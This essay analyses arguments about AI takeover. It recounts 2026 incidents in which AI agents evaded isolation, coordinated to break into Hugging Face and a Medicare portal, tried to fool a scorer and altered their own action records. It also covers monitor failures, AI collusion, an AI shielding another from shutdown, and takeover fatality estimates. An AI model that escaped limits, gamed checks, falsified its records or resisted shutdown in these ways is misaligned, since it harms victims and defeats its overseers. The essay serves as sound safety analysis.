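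Hanson's comparison of people living alongside AIs to pensioners living alongside the young has two weaknesses. Young people expect to grow old, and most love someone who is already old, so they have reasons to protect pensioners that an AI wouldn't share. And powerful groups have often kept the law among themselves while denying its protection to others, as American slaveholders did. AIs could enforce contracts with each other and ignore human claims to land. Hanson's argument is strongest if many AIs need courts to settle their own disputes and already share those courts with people, so that excluding people would mean rebuilding the system.

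### Who noticed the break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of several outside organisations. Two of these cases are well documented and provide evidence of how quickly ordinary checks work.

The larger incident began while OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using exercises that included some with no known solution. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool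 it.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided that the tests could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared service. The security team rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the message board, but the people leading that response didn't know the board's significance. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

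Hugging Face detected the attack itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits software that uses AI to pick out real threats from routine alarms. The company removed the intruders, cancelled the stolen credentials and told law enforcement without knowing whose AI was responsible. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but those models' safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, so the investigators switched to a model they could run on their own computers.

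OpenAI didn't know at first whose AI had attacked Hugging Face either. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. By then the agents were also breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. An alert about this on 19 July led the company to start shutting down the tests, and a day later it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

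It is less clear what ended the attack. Hugging Face threw the agents out, but Wijk and colleagues say the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. They don't know why so many ended at once, and no overseer is known to have deliberately stopped them at that point.

The second break-in was much smaller and went unnoticed for much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament in November. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

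OpenAI had identified the incident by 12 August, while reviewing old test records. Four weeks later it emailed an address that takes security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't see the email until the following afternoon. They rated the incident low impact, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
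|---|---|---|
| Break-in began | 11 July | 19 June |
| Victim noticed | Within 5 days, by itself | After 84 days, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI knew its agent was responsible | After 9 days | Within 54 days |
| OpenAI told the victim | After about 10 days | After 83 days |
| Victim closed the way in | Within 5 days | After 88 days |

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly point out that OpenAI already had suitable safeguards but hadn't switched them on. It monitored the written reasoning of many models in training, but not in these tests. It also left out the controls it applies to its public products, and later found that such controls can make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this exam. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That comparison favors the monitoring,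 because OpenAI had already improved it using what it learned from the incident.

But slow adoption, the other half of their case, gave no protection. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove the attack, and the model did its damage before any customer had decided whether to trust it.

The need for the agents' consent didn't protect against the attack either. Some agents that found the message board recognised the attack as unethical and refused to take part. Another hesitated because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO". The Soviet coup failed because the plotters couldn't easily replace the soldiers who refused, whereas here hundreds of other agents could do the same work.

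None of these agents was trying to take over anything, and they discussed their plans freely in their written reasoning. But they expected the scorer to read the records of their actions, so they also worked on ways to falsify those records. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An AI that expected human investigators to read its records would have a similar reason to alter them.

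### Pauses and outside investigations

As part of its response, OpenAI paused the stage of training in which models learn from rewards for the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August. The company now monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools during that stage or in tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

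OpenAI is also changing what it rewards. During one training run, some models received rewards after getting round the limits of their environment, which may have encouraged the behaviour that later caused the break-in. OpenAI now wants to reward models for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely. Correction is difficult because it is uncertain whether this will teach models to respect limits or only to avoid detection.

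There is some evidence of improvement. When another OpenAI agent broke into a system belonging to the state of New South Wales, the company told the state government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Carlsmith hoped that people would learn from failures before they became enormous, and here a company did learn from fairly small ones. But the company that decides to pause also decides when to resume, and each week of waiting gives competitors time to catch up. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

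Outside investigators could reduce reliance on a company's own judgment. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI invited them and gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. But they had only six days on the premises. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where their report notes otherwise. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some drafting decisions but not their main conclusions.

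Financial auditors face similar pressure from clients who can hire someone else, which is one reason the law requires large companies to have audits. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and study the training data.

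Developers, who hold the records, currently do most of the searching. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It says it is spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, with help from its own AI models. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

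### Which duties are legally binding

OpenAI chose to pause and let investigators in, but the law imposes some other duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for such companies. The incidents it covers mostly involve death, injury or a marked increase in catastrophic risk, so lawyers could argue about whether a break-in that hurt nobody counts. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

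In the United States, state officials are also investigating the Hugging Face attack. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked the company to preserve its documents.

Australia has announced the most since October, though little of it is law yet. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government said it would create an AI safety regulator. The regulator could impose large penalties on developers that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to report security incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government has also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident, which ask officials to consider reporting rules but don't impose any. EconoTimes'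 *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that there is no start date. The government hopes to introduce legislation in 2027.

The review also suggested a new offence for a company whose AI model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. This would fill a gap, because serious crimes usually require that somebody intended the act or knew about it, and when an agent breaks into a website without being told to, there may be no such person. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

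OpenAI is unlikely to be punished for the Medicare breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The article is a weak source because it is a partly machine-edited summary of news reports.

All of these duties fall on developers, so an AI would have a reason to care about them only if it cared what happened to its developer, or if the developer responded with closer monitoring and better training. A duty to report also covers only what somebody has noticed. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company would welcome mandatory reporting. He also agreed that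 if OpenAI hadn't sent its email, the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered".

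## Rival AIs and economic competition as checks

Other AI systems might notice a break-in that people would miss, and some might have their own reasons to stop it. The checks premise holds only if these systems also fail to stop a takeover.

Bostrom's 2012 argument for unlimited expansion concerned a superintelligence with no serious competitors. An agent that starts late may be unable to expand because competitors already hold everything within reach. One of the poorly understood complications he mentioned is that an AI might suspect that another superintelligence is simulating its world, and change its behaviour as a result.

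Rivals can also lead an AI to seek more resources. Resources it leaves alone may go to a competitor that could use them against it, so an AI that would have been content with one data centre might take ten to keep up. Rivalry restrains AIs only if each can protect what it has without taking more.

### How AIs could restrain one another

Suppose five AIs each control a tenth of the world's computing power and people control the other half. An AI that tried to seize everything would threaten the other four as well as people, so it would face opponents with nine-tenths of the world's computing power. The other AIs would have reason to resist it even if they didn't care about people.

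Developers could also encourage AIs to report one another, much as the United States Justice Department does with price-fixing companies. The first member of a cartel to confess can escape prosecution, so each has a reason to confess before the others do. If 20 AIs joined a plot and each had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that none did would be about 36%. With 100 AIs, it would be about 0.6%.

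But AIs may not decide independently. Carlsmith expects copies of one model to share flaws, and he expects the same, to some extent, of successive models and of models that different companies train in similar ways. If all 100 AIs always made the same choice, the chance of silence would still be 95%.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), argued that developers can make collusion difficult by design. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a 2025 essay that reprints the argument, lists six conditions that help AIs collude:

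- Only a few systems need to take part.
- The plot can succeed even if some of them refuse.
- They have similar histories and goals.
- Any of them can communicate with any other.
- They make repeated decisions and can see what the others did.
- They all know that these conditions hold.

The opposite conditions make collusion harder, and Drexler thinks developers have practical reasons to choose them anyway. Several different systems competing to answer a question will usually produce a better answer than one, and other systems can check that answer for mistakes. Each system needs only the information relevant to its task, and one that treats every problem separately cannot reciprocate past cooperation.

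If developers ask ten varied AI systems to look for a hidden back door in some security software, the systems can conceal it only if all ten keep quiet, because one honest system can point to the faulty lines and an engineer can check them. This protection is weaker when people can't check the warning themselves, because they can't tell an honest report from a false one made to discredit a rival.

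Critics reply that 20 AIs much cleverer than people could all do better by cooperating than by informing on one another, and would probably find a way to cooperate that the designers had missed. Drexler rejects the assumption that collusion is inevitable, and the critics haven't shown that it is. But his design suits systems that answer separate questions, whereas companies increasingly sell agents that remember earlier work and exchange messages.

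The agents that attacked Hugging Face all came from one developer, OpenAI, and could message each other. Some refused to take part, but the attack went ahead because it did not need every agent. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, so it matters whether developers can enforce Drexler's conditions as well as whether they choose them.

An AI guard might also fail without joining a conspiracy. Gemini 3 Flash protected another AI from shutdown with no obvious benefit to itself. That result covers only one model and a friendly relationship, so other guards may be less protective of the systems they watch. It still weakens the hope that AIs will shut each other down on request.

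### Takeover by one AI or by many

Even if no single AI could defeat everyone else, several might do it together, or might separately stop obeying people at about the same time. Carlsmith thinks that scenarios involving several AIs require more argument, because all the AIs involved must have bad enough goals.

| Kind of takeover | What it requires | What would make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| One system | One AI with bad goals and the means to defeat people and all other AIs | Rivals of similar strength, and strong security around each system |
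| Coordinated | Several AIs with bad goals, a way to cooperate, and a deal that each prefers to siding with people | Varied training, monitored messages, and rewards for reporting |
| Uncoordinated | Several AIs with bad goals that each break away for their own reasons within a short period | Enough time to deal with one failure before the next |

Carlsmith treats each running copy of a model as a separate AI. But if one copy escaped and then made the copies that helped it win, he would be inclined to call that a takeover by one system.

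Rival AIs are the main obstacle to a takeover by one system, but people who rely on them become more exposed to takeovers in which several systems collude or happen to break away at the same time. Suppose a company uses one AI to monitor another. An honest monitor makes the company safer, but one that colludes with the other AI, or happens to break away at the same moment, leaves the company worse off than having no monitor, because its staff have stopped checking the AI themselves.

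An uncoordinated takeover would happen only if several AIs broke away at about the same time. If they break away years apart, people can study the first failure and fix similar systems. Near-simultaneous failures are more likely if many models share a flaw.

### Deals that leave people out

A coordinated takeover also needs AIs to prefer one another as partners. Two AIs with exactly opposite goals would have nothing to gain from a deal, since anything that helped one would hurt the other. But most pairs of goals aren't exactly opposed. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and one that wants to count grains of sand might both prefer an even chance of controlling the world to certain deletion.

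Rival AIs wouldn't necessarily team up against people. Suppose people, AI A and AI B are dividing 100 units of resources, and any two of them can overpower the third. If the AIs agree to take 50 each, people get nothing. People could then offer A 60 units and keep 40, and B could respond by offering A 70 and keeping 30. Whatever the division, some pair can find another that both prefer, so no deal is secure.

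The outcome may depend on whose promises are believable. Bostrom suggested that AIs could bind themselves by openly changing their goals, which people can't do. In that case, A would prefer a dependable 50 units from B to a promise of 60 from people if it thought the chance of people breaking their word was more than one in six.

People have some advantages of their own, including courts and a long record of keeping contracts with strangers. AIs may also be no better at reading each other's goals than developers are now, especially if the AIs come from different companies.

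If AIs took power but stayed divided, competition between them could still help people. Thompson, who imagined a superintelligence taxing human miners, draws on the economics of how governments compete for residents. Suppose one AI takes 40% of what people produce and a neighbouring AI takes 30%. People who can move will go to the second AI, and the first will have to lower its tax or lose its workforce. But the AIs could agree to keep taxes high, as a cartel does with prices. They would also stop competing for people once machines could do the work more cheaply.

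### When competition does the damage

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the same loss of usefulness could disempower people without any takeover. They observe that economies and governments serve people reasonably well at present, partly because people vote and buy things, and partly because these institutions can't function without people. The second reason is easier to overlook because it has always been true.

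In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Shops sell coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work more cheaply, then by default money would stop going to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want.

Governments depend on people in several ways:

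- Taxes. A government that lives on its citizens' earnings has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. Some oil-rich states depend less on their citizens' taxes and so have less need to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect.
- Force. Automated soldiers and police might never refuse orders, as Soviet troops did in 1991, and they could also detect and stop a protest before it grew.
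- Everyday consent. Officials interpret rules, and most people obey the law without anyone forcing them to. AI administrators would reduce a government's need for both.

Culture has a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them. But an ideology that AIs could keep spreading would not need living followers to survive.

Competition would lead people to give up these protections even if they valued them. For example, a haulage company with a 2% profit margin might have staff check every decision its AI makes. If the checks add 3% to its costs, and its rivals drop them and cut their prices to match, it must drop them too or lose money. A government could require every company to keep the checks, but then the country's exports would cost more, and rival countries might also be automating their armies. Young people would also stop training for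 jobs they expected AI to take, so fewer people would be able to check the AI's decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another moves the problem to the second institution. If governments taxed AI companies and gave the money to citizens, for example, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their new wealth to lobby against the tax.

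Disempowerment can be relative, where people grow richer while their influence shrinks, or absolute, where they can no longer afford necessities. Suppose AIs run businesses for their own purposes, and these businesses own 1% of the world's wealth. They reinvest everything, so their wealth grows by 15% a year, while the 99% that people own grows by 5%. After 50 years, people would be more than 11 times as rich but would own only about half of the total. After 100 years, they would own about 1%. If the AI businesses then bid for farmland, people might struggle to outbid them.

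This argument doesn't need four of the seven premises. It can drop the goal premise because each AI could be doing what its owner asked, and the scale premise because no AI has to seek power. It can drop the other two because people hand over control themselves, so AIs have no opposition to overcome and no AI has to compare a takeover with a peaceful deal. The argument doesn't need orthogonality or instrumental convergence either.

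A weaker form of the conflict premise still holds, because businesses might find more profitable uses for the land and energy that people need to live. The argument depends mostly on the checks premise, which here means that voters, owners and governments all fail to reverse a process that might take decades and that they could watch happening. It also requires the outcome premise, that the loss is permanent.

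### Would people let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the most detailed reply, arguing that income from AI would still go to the people who own it. Even if AIs could earn wages, developers could make so many copies that competition would push wages down to the cost of running the AIs. Governments could also tax AI wages at more than 50%. Competition gives people no obvious reason to let AIs own property, since an owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible and keep all the proceeds. In the growth example, a two-thirds tax on the AI businesses' gains would keep people's share steady, and a law against AIs owning businesses would prevent the problem altogether.

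The reply accepts that most people could lose their power, but argues that it would probably go to a small group of other people. A few dozen politicians and executives would control the leading countries and AI companies. If their AIs were truthful, these people would learn that they were about to lose control, and a group that small could probably agree to prevent it. The reply gives a guess that, if developers solved the technical problem of controlling AI, everyone losing power would be about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

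Kulveit and colleagues argue that ownership may not be enough to keep people in power. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages, yet lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners also may not understand what their companies do. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one member of the team said they had little idea what the companies they held shares in were doing. A critic responded that shareholders get the profits anyway, which is true as long as the law keeps protecting them.

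The same team member expected AI rights to be the most important weak point and the first to fail. This is a problem for Salib and Goldstein, who want AIs to own property so that they have less reason to fight. The same property rights that make war less likely could also let people's share of the world shrink. Taxes on AI wealth might preserve both peace and people's share, provided governments still had a reason to collect them for people's benefit.

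Control by a small group of people would do little to protect everyone else. One commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks gradual disempowerment isn't existential by itself, but only because humanity's potential would "technically" be fulfilled if one billionaire killed almost everyone and lived richly among obedient AIs. Most people would not define existential catastrophe that narrowly.

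Commenters in the online discussion also disagree about how much truthful, obedient AI would help. Some think it would solve the problem, because people could ask where things were heading and what to do about it. Another points out that people's wishes conflict. Someone may want to be safe in twenty years and also want an assistant that never challenges their beliefs, and an AI that keeps them comfortable is still doing as they ask.

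*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticises the gradual disempowerment argument but develops a version of it that it calls more convincing than expected. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several blocs of countries, and customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who find this alarming use AI less and start fewer companies, so they lose influence. Those who hand the most control to AI gain on their neighbours and adopt beliefs that justify doing so, while humanity as a whole loses influence.

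This is at least a mechanism, but it works only if nearly everyone is fooled or outcompeted. One sceptic in the online discussion asked why no politician would win an election by pointing out that people were starving while AIs built monuments to themselves. A slow decline would give people many elections in which to notice the problem and better AI tools for working out what was wrong.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that gradual scenarios count only the feedback that makes things worse, and so describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Organised resistance has often changed how people use technology.

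The objection is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider laws, taxes and democratic reforms. They expect such measures to be temporary, because the more profit a rule costs, the more companies and countries gain by evading it. Still, opposition can form quickly, as when Australia promised a new AI regulator about two months after it learned of the Medicare breach. Whether that promise survives years of lobbying and foreign competition is a better test of Kulveit's argument than how quickly it was made.

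Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI and thinks it could begin before the most powerful systems exist, because people will act on what they believe is coming. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail.

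## What a takeover would mean for people

Even if every check fails and AIs take control of the world, the argument still needs the outcome premise, that the result for people is permanent and catastrophic. Some writers treat this as part of the takeover. Dung, for example, argues in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that AI will lead to "the permanent disempowerment of humanity, e.g. human extinction". But extinction is only one form of disempowerment. Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC and enslaved the survivors, but when it took Egypt in 30 BC it left most Egyptians farming, because it wanted their grain.

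A takeover could end in at least four ways.

| Outcome | Why the AIs might bring it about | Is it an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| AIs kill people on purpose | People threaten them, or they want people dead | Yes, if nobody survives or the survivors never recover |
| AIs kill people as a side effect | Their industry ruins the Earth, and they don't care enough to prevent it | Yes, if nobody survives or the survivors never recover |
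| People live without control | People are useful to them, or cost little to spare | Yes, if humanity's potential includes deciding its own future |
| People live well under AI rule | They care about people, or keep a bargain with them | Disputed |

An argument for one of these outcomes may not support the others. For example, an AI that wants the Earth's iron has a reason to dig up cities, but not to kill the people who move away.

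### What people could lose while staying alive

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power to do things from power over other people. Instrumental convergence is about power to do things, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and the patients gain too. So AIs becoming powerful doesn't imply that people become powerless. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that AIs would take things people need or use their power to control people.

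Even power over people isn't always bad. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. He separates three ways in which AIs could disempower people:

- Domination: AIs exercise illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation: people lose the ability to build a good life, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form friendships.
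- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

An AI takeover might end people's control over the future without changing their daily lives much. For example, the AI might pay people well to work for it but make every decision about the future itself.

Domination and incapacitation also depend on different facts about the AI. To dominate people, an AI must be strong enough to control them but still find their labour useful or their resistance a threat. Bales calls this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it might not exist, because any AI strong enough to control people might have no use for them. Incapacitation doesn't require an AI in this range, because an AI with goals that cover huge stretches of space and time could take the land and energy people live on even if people were no use or threat to it.

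In Bales's mildest scenario, people keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. The AIs might leave the Earth alone because they care slightly about people, or because people have weapons that would survive a first strike. People would lose their say in almost everything that happens in the galaxy, but nobody would have to die or obey an AI. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment, and mostly sets aside how bad each form of disempowerment would be. He concludes that the most radical forms require very strong assumptions about AIs' abilities and ambitions, and that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

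Other losses of control could be much less pleasant. Kulveit and colleagues describe one without a takeover, in which AIs produce culture mainly for one another. People might spend their time on entertainment that AIs had designed to exploit their weaknesses, which would amount to "a form of behavioral management". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts both this and Bales's scenarios as losing control, though neither source uses the phrase.

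### Killing people in order to win

People are most dangerous to an AI before it has taken over, and an AI barely strong enough to take over has the most reason to kill them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues this in a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). A weak AI might carry out threats to make people back down, or might have no way to be sure it was safe while they were alive. A very powerful one could keep the chance of serious trouble from people below one in a billion using far less than a trillionth of its resources.

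Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, agrees in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He adds that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and that the danger rises with the number of rogue AIs. If ten rogue AIs each had an independent 5% chance of finding a pandemic useful, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did. But an AI that still needed human allies would have a reason to kill fewer people.

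Christiano thinks a war between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If one side in a war grows a few days faster than the other, it might end up with most of the world, so it might seize farmland and power stations that it would otherwise have left alone. For a society as a whole, growing a few days faster makes almost no difference in the long run.

Soares thinks people might still build a rival AI after an AI had completely defeated them. He expects the AI to find it easier to kill everyone than to monitor clever people trying to evade it. One commenter replied that even several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with what the people themselves use. Bales suggests that an AI might only have to keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. So the threat of a rival gives an AI a strong reason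 to stop people from building AI, but a much weaker reason to kill them.

### Heat, sunlight and other side effects

Christiano thinks rapid industrial growth would be a more important cause of death than the Earth freezing after an AI wraps the Sun in solar collectors, which is the usual picture of accidental extinction. The heat that growth would produce shows why. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight and has to radiate it all back into space. If AIs doubled energy use every year from today's level of about 20 trillion watts, using fuel such as hydrogen for nuclear fusion, the extra heat alone would warm the planet by less than 1°C after six years. After about twelve and a half years, it would match all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and the planet would be roughly 50°C hotter.

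An AI could keep people alive by growing more slowly on Earth or building in space. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Because an AI might eventually use resources from many galaxies, he estimates that even preserving the Earth's environment would reduce its eventual resources by less than a billionth. He thinks an AI might give up even less by moving people into shelters while it ruined the rest of the planet, or by scanning their brains and running them as software.

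Leaving a gap in the solar collectors for Earth's sunlight also looks like a small sacrifice, since it would take only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* compares this to asking a billionaire for $77, which is about the same fraction of his fortune. Yudkowsky argues that giving up even that little is still a loss. He adds that even if the billionaire spent his whole fortune at random in lots of $77, he would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases. There are far more possible purchases than that, so giving you $77 would probably not be among them.

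An AI might also never want so much energy. Yudkowsky replies that developers would regard an AI that retired to the woods with a small solar panel as a failure, and would build another. He cites a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the program the model had to break into failed to start. The model found a way into the system running the test, started a new copy of the program, and had it print the answer. This is good evidence that developers are training AIs to be persistent, but weaker evidence that an AI would want a whole star's energy, because o1 was persisting at a task somebody had given it.

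*On Eating the Sun* (2025) raises the possibility that an AI would take the Sun apart to build computers, since the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of the Earth. In that case, a gap in the collectors wouldn't help. But people need light and food more than they need the Sun, and an AI could light the Earth artificially with the same tiny share of the energy. Human bodies use only about 1/200,000 as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight.

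The two sides largely agree that sparing people would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources, but they disagree about whether the AI would have any reason to give up that share. Soares says that a truly indifferent AI can take both the Sun's energy and the energy stored in living things, so it will burn the forests if they yield more energy than it takes to harvest them.

### Would an AI care a little about people?

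Christiano thinks an AI that took over would quite possibly spend a tiny share of its resources on people. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend more than that on things like the environment and respect for gods they don't believe in. He expects the process that forms an AI's preferences to be messy, like the one that formed ours. He could accept even odds that an AI wouldn't care at all about the civilisation that created it, but not near certainty.

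An AI would have to care about people enough to give up the resources needed to spare them. If it would give up a trillionth of its resources for them, and sparing them took a billionth, it would let them die. Small dislikes also matter when so few resources are at stake. An AI that was slightly irritated by people, or preferred the Earth without them, would lose little by acting on that.

Soares objects that getting an AI to care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as getting it to share our values entirely. In an earlier post, *Niceness is unnatural*, he argues that human kindness depends on many details that would be different in a very different mind. He grants that an AI might well care a little about something resembling people. But it might then replace us with a version it liked better, much as people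 who are fond of dogs have bred some of them into shapes that can hardly breathe.

This is a serious worry, but it counts against confident predictions that people would survive as well as confident predictions that they would die. If we don't know which details an AI would get wrong, we also don't know that every error would be fatal. Today's AIs learn from enormous amounts of human writing, in which killing people is usually wrong and leaving them alone is usually right. An AI might learn that rule without sharing the rest of our values.

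A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that a takeover would itself be evidence that the AI didn't care about people. If developers had managed to make it care, it probably wouldn't have seized power. That is a good reason to think such an AI is less likely to care about people, but it could still care about them while caring more about something else. The commenter's example is an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses itself, but only 10 for each star people use. Killing 8 billion people would lose it 8 billion points, as much as it would gain from 8 million stars. It would slow its expansion to keep people alive, but it would never give them a star, because it gains more from using each one itself.

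AIs might also spare people because someone else wanted them to. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might one day meet aliens who would offer something in exchange for our survival. He also takes seriously the idea of acausal trade, in which parties who can never meet cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. The same commenter put the chance that aliens would give an AI a reason to keep people alive at 5% to 10%, but the chance that training would give it a preference for doing so at only about 1%. Soares accepts that an AI might sell records of our brains to aliens, but he has little confidence in arguments based on acausal trade. Nobody has evidence about what aliens would trade for, so this is a weak reason for hope.

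Greenblatt lists three ways in which an AI could care slightly and people could still die:

- It might be so impatient that even a month's delay matters a lot to it. Such an AI would also be less likely to attempt a takeover, since it would care less about the distant rewards.
- Several AIs might be racing one another for resources, so that any one of them that stopped to protect people would fall behind.
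- It might simply never get round to it, as people and organisations often neglect cheap things that matter very little to them.

### How many people would die?

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people then living will die on average, and that the chance of human extinction is about 25%. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. His estimates assume a takeover, so they don't measure how likely one is. They also exclude cases in which AIs gain power mainly through deals with people that the AIs then honour.

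| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| AIs that actively want people dead | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, if industry hasn't caused extinction |

He adds these up to roughly a 25% chance that everyone dies. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half. He counts it as death if an AI changes people so much without their consent that they become different people, so these figures include some cases in which their bodies would survive.

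The largest figure for extinction depends heavily on a guess about whether AIs would have even a small motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would and, if they did, about an 85% chance that the motive would be enough. Multiplying these gives 72%, which leaves a 28% chance of mass death from industry. He lowers the 28% slightly because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. The commenter put the chance of even a small motive at no more than 10% to 15%. Using the middle of that range and keeping the rest of Greenblatt's reasoning gives about an 89% chance of mass death from industry. Experiments on present AIs can't settle which guess is closer, because the question is what an AI would do with power that none of them has.

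In a comment on Soares's essay, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, and he later lowered it to about 20%. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. These figures are best read as rough statements of uncertainty, but they make it hard to defend either the claim that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone or the hope that it would kill no one.

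Greenblatt doesn't think the disagreement over whether a takeover would kill everyone should change what people do, since he considers a takeover terrible either way. Soares is also more concerned about what happens to the rest of the universe. Another commenter on Soares's essay objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed. On that view, it would be misleading to tell them that a takeover means certain death when the speaker is mainly worried about the rest of the universe.

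### Would life under AI rule be a catastrophe?

Some philosophical views imply that a future without humanity wouldn't be so bad. Thorstad lists several, though he objects to the argument on other grounds. Jan Narveson and Johann Frick deny that we make the world better by improving the lives of people who would otherwise never exist. David Benatar's work suggests that our descendants might suffer, so preventing their existence might spare them harm. Others have considered that the beings who replaced us might be wiser and more numerous.

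Narveson and Frick's view weakens the claim that extinction is terrible because it prevents trillions of future lives, but the view doesn't make killing the 8 billion people alive now acceptable. It matters most for an outcome in which no one is killed and humanity goes extinct because people live out their lives in comfort without having children.

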